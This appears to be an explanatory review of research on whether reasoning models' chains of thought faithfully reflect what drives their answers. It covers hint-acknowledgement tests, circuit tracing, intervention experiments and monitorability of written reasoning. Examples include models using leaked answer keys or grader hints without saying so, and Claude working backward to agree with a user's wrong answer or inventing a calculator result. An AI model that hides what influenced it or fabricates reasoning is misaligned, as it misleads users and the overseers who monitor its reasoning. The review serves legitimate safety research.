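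The scores support the claim that much of this text is unnecessary for the answer once the rest is in place, but calling it "decorative" claims more than the method can show. A low score may only mean that the model corrected the altered number, as in the adding-mistakes test. The model also answers immediately after the step, so the method can miss a plan that affects the answer only later, as forced answering missed the decision in sentence 13. And if a model is already nearly certain of its answer to an easy problem, no step can make it much more certain.

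### Whether readers can identify the steps that matter

Tutek and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a step supported the model's answer. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the drop in that answer's probability after the model unlearned the step. Excluding steps whose unlearning made the answer more likely raised the correlation to 0.27. However, the participants rated how well the step supported the answer, not how much the model had relied on it.

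Du and colleagues asked directly about importance, using language models as the readers. They defined a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

advantage = Q − V

V is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer when restarted just before the step, and Q is the probability that it does so when restarted just after. The step's advantage is Q − V, which in the Huhulian example is 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12. Restarts that repeated the step were not filtered out, partly because a model that nearly always repeats the step leaves too few other restarts to compare.

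Researchers took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, had Qwen3 models write ten responses to each, and restarted the model 50 times from every step. Fifty restarts are too few to detect a small change reliably, so they grouped neighbouring steps at which the answer had similar probabilities and looked for lasting jumps between groups. They counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the answer's probability by more than 10 percentage points. When they repeated the selection using half of the restarts, they confirmed at least 97% of the chosen steps with the other half.

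Only about 2% of the steps Qwen3-1.7B wrote were consequential with thinking mode off, and about 0.5% with it on. These figures exclude gradual changes and jumps that the researchers could not attribute to a single step. Responses to the hardest problems nearly always had at least one consequential step, while many responses to easy problems had none.

Four judge models, with up to 32 billion parameters, then read the question, the correct answer and the whole response, and estimated the advantage of each step. Du and colleagues scored the judges by how well their rankings put consequential steps first. The best judge scored 0.065. Random ranking would score about 0.02, and a perfect judge would score only about 0.6 because the measurements of importance were noisy.

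Training the same models on measured examples helped, but mainly for responses that ended in a wrong answer:

| | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score of trained models | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Approximate best possible score | 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the top-ranked 0.5% | 55% to 60% | 8% to 16% |

Part of this difference may arise because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer, which a reader can recognise without understanding how the model went wrong. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to spot than the idea that made a solution work. Larger trained models did little better than small ones, which suggests that the text contains limited information about which steps matter. The study did not test human readers, who might do better or worse.

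Readers may still be able to judge whether a step is correct, but if they grade every step equally, they will put most of their effort into steps that made little difference to the answer. They also can't expect to find the steps that mattered by choosing those that look important. Restarts can identify many of these steps before grading starts. Du and colleagues describe earlier work that used restarts to label steps for training graders, but it ran only eight restarts per step and used a different model to write the continuations. That model may not depend on the same steps.

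## Influences on the answer that the text leaves out

Altering or removing a model's written steps can't reveal an influence that the model never wrote down. To test for such influences, researchers give the model a question with a hint that points to a particular answer, then check whether the model reports the hint's effect in its reasoning. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares this to slipping a student a note with an answer before an exam, then checking whether the student admits to using it.

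The model answers each question twice, first without the hint and then with it. Researchers keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, because in the rest the hint had no visible effect to report. They then count how often the model acknowledges the hint in its written reasoning. If a model switches to the hinted answer on 30 of 100 questions and gives the hint as a reason in 12 of those 30, its acknowledgement rate is 40%.

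In one test, an anatomy question came with a hint that the answer was C. The model, Step-3.5-Flash, wrote that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, which would make A correct. It then wrote, "But the answer key says C", and chose C. If the model had instead argued for C without mentioning the answer key, a reader could not have told that the hint mattered.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts their finding that cues such as an expert's suggested answer regularly shifted models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tried the method on two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

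### Twelve models and six kinds of hint

Young repeated the test with twelve open-weight reasoning models from nine developers, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The test had 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 on general knowledge and 198 on graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong option, which Young picked at random.

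Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer:

| Hint | Answers changed to the hinted option | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag lists this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
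| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| The options appear in a new order, with this one first | 186 | not judged |

Across the five hints that added text, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the 10,276 changes. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Size explained little of this variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Newer models from DeepSeek and Qwen did better than older ones from the same developers. Young concludes that training matters more than size. These comparisons fit that conclusion, but the models differ in too many ways for the study to show which part of the training made the difference.

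DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. An acknowledgement rate therefore depends on the hint's wording and the judge's criteria as well as on the model.

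Models tended to leave out the two hints that involve social pressure, although Young had expected them to leave out the metadata and grader hints most often. One explanation Young offers is that admitting deference conflicts with training to reason independently, while training to flag ethical violations makes a model more likely to mention a stolen answer key.

Some of the unacknowledged changes may not have been due to the hints. Each model answered only once per condition, so a model whose answers vary between runs could have switched to the hinted option by chance. Reordering the options, which added no text, moved 186 answers to the target. If chance also accounted for 186 of the 650 answers that moved when the hint was an earlier conversation, the acknowledgement rate among the remaining 464 would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. The same correction would raise the other rates by less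 and would not change their order.

### Thinking text and answer text

A reasoning model can mention a hint in its thinking text but not in its answer to the user. Young searched both for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". Averaged across the models, about 87.5% of the thinking texts contained such words, compared with 28.6% of the answers. Every model showed a gap. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

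Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, recorded where hint words appeared in 10,506 responses that followed a hint. They appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of responses, in both the thinking text and the answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

Young describes the gap as suppression, but in most of the responses with a large gap, the answer was just a letter. The prompt had asked the models to select exactly one option. GPT-OSS-120B gave only a letter in 447 of 452 cases involving the grader hint. Such an answer leaves out all of the reasoning, so its failure to mention the hint is not evidence that the model was hiding the hint in particular.

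Other answers were actively misleading. One question concerned diabetic patients with urinary catheters, and the hint pointed to option D, that mineral deposits are less likely to form on their catheters. DeepSeek-R1's thinking text gave a medical reason for option B. Its answer then defended D with an argument that had not appeared in the thinking text, saying that these patients produce more dilute urine, which contains fewer minerals. GPT-OSS-120B once wrote in its thinking that it would not state that D was false, "to avoid confusion". This is better evidence of a deliberate omission than an answer that gives only a letter.

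The word search probably overstates how often the thinking texts acknowledged a hint. Its lists include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in thousands of tokens of reasoning for other reasons. The thinking texts still clearly acknowledged hints more often than the answers did, so a high acknowledgement rate in the thinking text is little help to a user who sees only the answer.

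### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

A model might write that a professor suggested B, then that its own analysis also led to B. Here the model mentions the hint but denies that it affected the answer. The results depend heavily on whether this counts as acknowledging the hint.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three methods to classify the same 10,276 changed answers. A search for set phrases found acknowledgements of the hint in 74.4% of them. A combined method searched for the phrases first, then took a majority vote of three language models on the texts without a match, and found 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which looked for reliance on the hint, found 69.7%. The highest and lowest figures differ by 12.9 percentage points.

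The choice of method also changed the ranking of the models:

| Model | Combined method | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
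| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the combined method and seventh by Claude's judgement. The two methods' rates differed most for the professor hint, where the combined method found acknowledgements in 97.3% of cases and Claude in 53.9%. In 883 cases only the combined method counted the text as an acknowledgement, and in two cases only Claude did. For the grader hint, the rates were 2.9 percentage points apart.

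Claude counted more responses as mentioning the metadata hint than phrase matching did. It accepted indirect references, such as a remark that D seemed "most consistent with the expected format", which contains none of the set phrases.

Young considers both readings defensible and had no human labels to decide between them. But in these cases the answer had already changed to match the hint. If the hint caused the change, a model that credits its own independent analysis misdescribes how it reached its answer, so Claude's stricter reading is closer to what faithfulness means. The mention could still help someone monitoring the model for outside influence, because it identifies the hint as a possible source.

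### Correct hints and wrong hints

Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) compared correct and incorrect hints, using problems without answer options so that the options could not act as hints. It tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 100 problems from each of three mathematics collections and one collection of logic puzzles. Each hint either quoted a professor or looked like leaked data. It stated the answer outright or, for mathematics problems only, gave it as an arithmetic expression to work out.

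GPT-4o solved 17.5% of problems from AIME, a math competition, without a hint and 70.8% when the prompt leaked the correct answer. Only 3.1% of its responses acknowledged the leak, so the hint must have changed roughly half of the answers without being mentioned in the reasoning.

When a professor stated the answer outright, Gemini mentioned incorrect hints much more often than correct ones:

| Problems | Gemini, correct hint | Gemini, incorrect hint | GPT-4o, correct hint | GPT-4o, incorrect hint |
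|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.0% | 25.7% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| GSM-Hard (word problems) | 10.6% | 62.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MATH-500 | 2.2% | 48.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| UniADILR (logic) | 35.1% | 46.7% | 17.4% | 40.4% |

These percentages cover all responses in the required format, including those where the hint made no difference, so they can't be compared directly with Young's. Gemini's figure for incorrect hints on AIME also comes from only 35 responses. But the contrast on the other two mathematics sets is large. One likely reason is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives the model a reason to mention it, while a correct hint doesn't. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

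If this pattern holds generally, tests that use only wrong hints overestimate how often models report what influenced them. They would be most misleading about influences that make an answer look better, such as a leaked test solution.

Marioriyad and colleagues found that both models rarely acknowledged leaked answers, and suggest that training discourages them from admitting they used privileged information. A simpler explanation is that the models could reasonably have taken the hint as text to ignore in their responses, because it included a note for a research assistant to delete the line before prompting the model.

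### How an unmentioned hint changes the reasoning

A hint could lead a model to write one clearly false step that it would otherwise have rejected, or it could bias many small choices in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues tested which happens by copying reasoning written with a hint in the prompt into the same prompt without the hint. They used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They tested it on 40 general-knowledge questions for which a professor's wrong suggestion raised the share of responses giving the suggested answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor.

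They cut this text after its first sentence, placed that sentence after the question without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times. They then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. A companion post, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, gives an example of how to read the results. If the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time with no transplanted text and 30% of the time after eight transplanted sentences, those sentences have made the hinted answer 20 percentage points more likely.

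The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the whole text rather than jumping at a single sentence. The model without the hint didn't immediately reject what it had been given. The hint seems to have affected which facts the model brought up, how it worded them, and whether it went back to check them. With a hint, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and regard it as real but biased reasoning, not a story made up to fit a settled answer.

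The transplanted steps shifted the answer even without the hint, which shows that the written steps carried some of the hint's influence. This doesn't rule out that the model reached its answer early and then wrote a one-sided case for it, because such a case could also shift the answers of a model that had not seen the hint and produce the same rising curve.

Bias spread over many small choices is hard for a reader to find. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes informal tests in which smaller models found no problems in reasoning written with a hint. Even leading models often agreed with this reasoning, although leading models could easily answer the questions on their own. A simple classifier using word counts could tell hinted from unhinted texts 65% to 75% of the time, compared with presumably about 50% for guessing. A labeller grading one step at a time might approve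 nearly every sentence in a hinted text, since the bias lies mainly in which sentences the model included.

The same process can produce bias even when nobody has planted a hint. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, changing only the name on each of eight résumés to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. They grouped the sentences in the model's reasoning by meaning, then used a regression to estimate that differences in which kinds of sentence appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between Black women and White men. For example, the model could describe a candidate as too senior for the role or treat seniority as an advantage. The effect was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

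### Whether leaving out a hint makes the reasoning unfaithful

*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that people also leave out many influences when they explain their decisions, and asks why we should expect more from a language model. Zaman and Srivastava tested this objection experimentally. They hold that leaving out an influence may only make a text incomplete rather than unfaithful.

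In one study, researchers ran the usual hint test on three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At least 80% of the reasoning texts failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. The researchers tested the texts that omitted it in two other ways, by replacing the reasoning with dots and by making the model unlearn individual steps. For Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the text with dots changed the answer in up to 60% of cases, and unlearning at least one step changed it in at least half of the cases where that test applied. Many of the texts that omitted the hint therefore still contained something the answer depended on.

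Their second experiment sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of them mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, but it stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. It hardly rose for hints in metadata or for black squares marking an option. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the responses left out the hint because they were incomplete.

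But the measure rises with k for any model that occasionally mentions the hint. If 10 of 100 responses mention it, the chance that a sample includes at least one of them is 10% for a sample of one and about 84% for a sample of sixteen. The flat results for the other hints may only mean that the models almost never mentioned them. The experiment shows that these models could often report the professor's influence, but a user who reads one response probably won't see it mentioned.

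Their third experiment is the most informative, because it separates the hint's effect through the text from its effect around the text. Let x be the prompt without the hint and c the reasoning the model wrote for it, and let x_h and c_h be the prompt with the hint and the reasoning that followed. If p is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

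indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose (with invented numbers) that p is 10% with no hint and the reasoning written without it, 35% with the hint and that same reasoning, and 45% with no hint but the reasoning the hint produced. The direct effect of the hint is 25 points (35 minus 10), and its indirect effect through the reasoning is 35 points (45 minus 10).

Using texts that did not mention the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found that the hint had an indirect effect in all three models on all three sets of questions. This effect was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata revealed the answer, and the indirect effect was larger with the black squares. These results agree with those of the transplants, which were done in a different set of models.

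The researchers used a language model to detect mentions of the hint, but it was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31% against their own labels. They repeated the dots and unlearning tests on texts containing none of the hint's words, and the findings held. The estimates of direct and indirect effects may still include some texts that mentioned the hint.

Together, these results show that an unmentioned hint is poor evidence that the written steps played no part in the answer. They do not show that the steps explain the answer. If the model argued for D because of the professor's suggestion, then text that omits the suggestion leaves out the main cause of the answer, however much the argument contributed and whether we call the text incomplete or unfaithful.

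### Hints that take work to use

Most of these hints are very easy to use, because a model only has to copy a letter, which it can do in a single forward pass without writing anything down. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, the study by Chen and colleagues, objected that the result is therefore weak evidence about reasoning long enough that a model has to write it out, such as planning how to deceive a developer.

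*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, not as a report on everything that affected its answer. METR asked whether the text contains enough for developers to monitor models in practice. When it modified Anthropic's tests so that using a clue took complex reasoning, the models almost always wrote out that reasoning. METR also built a detector that could often identify when a model had used a clue, even if the model did not write that it had.

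The results for arithmetic hints in *Unspoken Hints* support the same conclusion. Gemini acknowledged between 69% and 93% of the hints that it had to work out from an expression, and GPT-4o acknowledged between 3% and 39%, usually well above its rate for answers stated outright. In each of these conditions, the change in accuracy was no larger than the share of responses that acknowledged the hint. We would expect this if the models mostly wrote down the hints they used, although the totals can't confirm it for individual responses.

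METR's result concerns how a model uses a hint, and the written reasoning can include all of that work without the reason the model trusted the hint. A simple preference could also affect a long piece of reasoning one sentence at a time. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that this influence is limited because the model has to recognise, within a single forward pass, that a sentence favours the answer it leans towards. The model can do this easily when the answer is one a professor suggested, but not when it is a plan with many dependent steps, unless the model could work out much of the plan without writing.

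## Comparing the text with the computation inside the network

A hint test can show that a professor's suggestion changed an answer, but not how the network used it. Probes can read an answer from the activations before the model writes it, but they don't show how the network computed it. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow the computation itself and compare it with the written steps.

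### How circuit tracing works

Neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. Researchers at Anthropic therefore built a replacement model, described in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which imitates part of the network using units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas. To label a feature, a researcher reads the passages that activate it and looks for what they have in common.

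Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an instruction-tuned model, using 30 million features. For each prompt they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features and how much each contributed to the next. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s → t) is the strength of its connection to t. If a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin" (invented numbers), it contributes 2. The researchers then removed the features and links that contributed little to the output, and grouped the remaining features by meaning.

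Their introductory example was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was reasoning in two steps and using a shortcut at the same time.

A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed features in Claude itself. When they inhibited the Dallas features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

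### The same digit reached in three ways

Lindsey and colleagues used the method on three short maths problems. In each one, Claude's written reasoning included a decimal beginning with 8, and they traced how the network chose that digit.

In the first prompt, the user asked Claude for floor(5 · √0.64), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4, and asked Claude to think step by step but be brief. Claude wrote that √0.64 = 0.8, that 5 × 0.8 = 4, and that the answer was 4. The graph showed that the network had taken the square root, as the text stated. Features for 64 and for square roots led to a feature for "the square root of 64 is 8", which led to the digit 8.

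For the second prompt, Claude had to compute floor(5 · cos(23423)), with no suggested answer. It had no calculator and can't work out this cosine directly, but it wrote "Using a calculator, cos(23423) ≈ -0.8939" and arrived at −5. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. The graph contained features for writing a decimal that starts with 0, but no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They can't rule out that the graph missed some computation, such as the model favouring certain digits because cosines are most often close to 1 or −1.

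The third prompt asked for the same cosine expression but added that the user had got 4. Claude now wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, that five times this was about 4, and that the user was right. But the network had worked backward from the user's 4 to a cosine that would produce it. In the graph, features for the 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to a feature for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8", and then to the digit 8.

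Two further experiments support this reading. Claude normally gave 8 a probability of 67% as the next token, but this fell to 9% or less when the researchers inhibited any one of the five groups of features on the path. The researchers also changed the answer the user claimed to have found to 1, 2 or 3. Claude then gave the cosine as 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, respectively, and agreed with the user each time. On the square root problem, it answered 4 whatever the user claimed.

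When the user claimed 3, Claude reached the right answer from a false cosine, so outcome supervision would have rewarded it.

Changing the user's claim requires no access to the network, and the sequence 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 already suggests division by 5. Tracing adds direct evidence that the division happened inside the network before Claude wrote the cosine. Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear guess about what they would find, and they point out that auditing a model without one would be harder. Nor do their graphs explain why Claude used the suggestion at all, because the method does not trace what makes attention pick out one token rather than another. (Probes can predict this kind of motivated reasoning before the model writes any of it, as Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found.)

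Each graph also covers only one digit. The first graph shows that the network took the square root, but not how it then multiplied and rounded.

Claude can also work backward without a hint. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude began the next line. In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers chose a different planned word and activated its features, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. To do this, it had to write the earlier part of the line to lead to that word.

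### Adding one way and describing another

Barez and colleagues use the case of 36 + 59, which also comes from Lindsey and colleagues, as an example of unfaithful explanation. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, one path roughly estimated the sum as near 92, while a parallel path worked out only the last digit. The second path used a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

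The schoolbook method that Claude described afterwards is partly right. The network did combine the 6 and the 9, but it estimated the rest of the sum instead of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add through a separate process, so its explanations need not match how it adds.

The feature for 6 + 9 also appeared in text that contains no visible sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume was published in 1960, it helped the model predict the year 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the most likely year became 1998. This is good evidence that the feature's label describes its function correctly.

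### Swapping features between runs

Researchers can also find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, used this technique on two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They gave each model grade-school word problems, both alone and preceded by three examples solved step by step.

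They recorded the activations at the last token of each input, in an early layer. They then copied the values of some features from the run with worked solutions into the run without them, and measured the effect on the correct answer:

Δ log P = log P(answer after the swap) − log P(answer before the swap)

In the larger model, copying just two features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 3.2 in one setting, which makes that answer about 25 times as likely if the logarithms are natural. In the smaller model, copying features brought no reliable gain and often made the correct answer less likely. The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes a model's reasoning more faithful, but only if the model is large enough.

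Because the swap took place at the end of the input, the experiment shows only that the worked examples changed how the larger model processed the problem, not that the model relied on steps it wrote itself. The other prompt had no examples, so the benefit could have come from including solved problems at all rather than from including their steps. In the larger model, features chosen at random often worked better than those that differed most between the two runs. The researchers take this to mean that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features, but it also means that their method did not identify which features mattered. The study tested only two models, so it can't show why the effect depends on size or whether it continues in larger models.

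### Tracing longer reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successful cases, and even in those the graphs capture only a small part of what the model did. Their three maths problems therefore can't show how often Claude's reasoning is faithful. They also warn that finding nothing suspicious would be weak evidence of safety, since the method could easily have missed the important computation.

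The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, and modern reasoning can run to thousands of words. Language models might do some of this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model scores graphs on several qualities, including whether the mechanism contradicts the studied model's own account of it.

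Much of the later work uses small models. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, the open Circuit Tracer library first supported models with 1 and 2 billion parameters and has since added one with 4 billion. Anthropic also tried attribution graphs on a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, when assessing its alignment.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, reduced the cost by tracing only a few tokens in each sentence. They chose tokens that the model had been unsure about and whose replacement would change the rest of the sentence. They then compared the traced features with a summary of the model's activations for the same sentences, and trained a detector to treat a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. The model under study was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These are the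 shares of texts that each method classified correctly:

| Questions | Language model reading the text | Adding mistakes | Tracing every token | Tracing selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 52.9% | 57.5% | out of memory | 69.0% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 61.1% | 51.1% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 73.7% | 71.6% | 63.0% | 77.0% |
| HLE (biology) | 70.2% | 46.4% | out of memory | 78.0% |

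The traced features evidently contain information that the other methods lack. But people labelled each text by judging whether it met set criteria for unfaithfulness, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgements of faithfulness applies to the detector too. The detector also transferred poorly between algebra and the other subjects, so it may have learned signs of unfaithfulness specific to one kind of question.

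### When the test changes the computation

Tests that intervene on a model assume that, apart from the change, the model keeps working in the same way. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, argues that this assumption can fail. The researchers had GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, add pairs of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the reasoning adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546.

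The researchers changed one digit in the text, for example turning "511 + 30 =" into "611 + 30 =", and checked what the model wrote next. If it was using the text, it should have written 641. On average across the steps they tested, the model followed the altered text 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum from the previous sentence, it gave the original number about half the time.

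A low figure like this would normally suggest that the steps are partly post-hoc. To find out whether the edit itself was responsible, Kang and colleagues focused on the second addition, which adds 30. They first changed the number inside the network, one layer at a time, instead of in the text. Changes in layers 5 to 19 mostly led to the altered sum, while changes in earlier or later layers mostly left the original sum. They suggest that the early layers detect that something is wrong and the model then stops relying on the altered number, but that a change in the middle layers comes too late for the early layers to detect.

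Next they controlled the model's attention. They recorded attention patterns while it worked on 20 other additions, then imposed these patterns on runs with an altered step:

| Attention pattern during the altered step | Model followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 21.1% |
| Copied from other runs with an altered step | 14.7% |
| Copied from runs with no alteration | 73.3% |

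Copying attention from another problem can't explain the difference, because the researchers did that in both of the last two conditions. More likely, the model normally reads the previous sum and adds to it, but uses other information when that sum looks wrong. If so, the text was part of the computation until the researchers edited it, and tests that corrupt a step will underestimate how much a model relies on its written reasoning. Unlike the models that wrote "Wait, no" after an inserted error, this one made the correction inside the network and wrote the right next number without comment.

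The 73.3% may also misstate normal reliance, because imposing an attention pattern is another intervention. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing an unimportant part of a network activated a dormant pathway, making that part look important. Their own evidence comes mainly from one step of an easy task, using reasoning they had put into a fixed format, and the effect was weaker at most other steps.

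The argument applies less to attribution graphs than to the experiments that confirm them. A graph describes an unedited run. But to check the path from the user's 4 to the cosine of 0.8, Lindsey and colleagues set groups of features to minus five times their normal value, and Claude may have responded by computing its next digit differently. Such checks are still needed, because the replacement model can produce the same output as Claude through steps that Claude does not take.

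## Reasoning that is done without being written

A model needs its written steps only for problems it can't solve in a single forward pass. How far to trust a chain of thought therefore depends partly on what the model can solve without one, and the range of problems models can solve this way grew quickly in 2026.

### The limit on serial computation

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then rearranges the cups eight times, and the prompt lists the rearrangements. A person would follow the ball through the list in eight steps. A network can instead merge the first rearrangement with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time, leaving four. A second round of merging leaves two, and a third leaves one. Doubling the length of the list adds only one more round.

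But each round uses some of the network's layers, and the number of layers is fixed, so any network that works this way will fail on a long enough list. If the model writes down where the ball is after each rearrangement, each pass only has to read the last position and apply the next rearrangement.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) describes a theoretical limit on transformers that answer immediately. They can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve by doing many operations in parallel. Theorists believe that several standard problems lie outside this class, including tracking rearrangements over lists of any length and working out whether two points in a network are connected. Written steps get around the limit by carrying results from late layers back to the first.

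A model without enough layers to solve a problem unwritten can still skip the written steps and get the answer wrong. Training pushes it to write them. On such problems, attempts that include written intermediate results reach the right answer more often, so reinforcement learning makes those attempts more common. Korbak and colleagues distinguish needing written steps to solve a problem from a propensity to write steps that the model could do without. A propensity is less dependable, because a change in training could remove it without making the model worse at the task.

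### Why needed text should be easier to monitor

Much of the work on necessity concerns monitorability rather than faithfulness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) defines it in a way that is easier to measure, as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's actions. The property might be why the model gave an answer, what steps it took, or whether its output has a flaw such as cheating on a programming task.

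Monitorability, unlike faithfulness, depends on who is reading, what they want to know and what else they can see. METR's detector could often identify when a model had used a clue that its written reasoning didn't mention, so the reasoning was incomplete but still monitorable in this respect. A model could also record every step accurately in a shorthand that no monitor can interpret, which would make the text faithful but useless for monitoring.

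*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) argues that how much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning depends on whether the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) recounts the argument. In the well-known hint tests, the model could have reached the hinted answer without writing anything, so its text could be a rationalisation, and it could leave out the hint and still reach the same answer. When a task is too hard for the model to do without writing, the text is part of the computation and must contain whatever the computation needs from it, which a monitor can then find.

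The experiments support this. Emmons and colleagues gave models tasks they could not do without a chain of thought, and monitors that read it performed perfectly or almost perfectly. METR got a similar result when it made its clues hard to use. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. This is also consistent, though length is only a rough sign that a model needed what it wrote.

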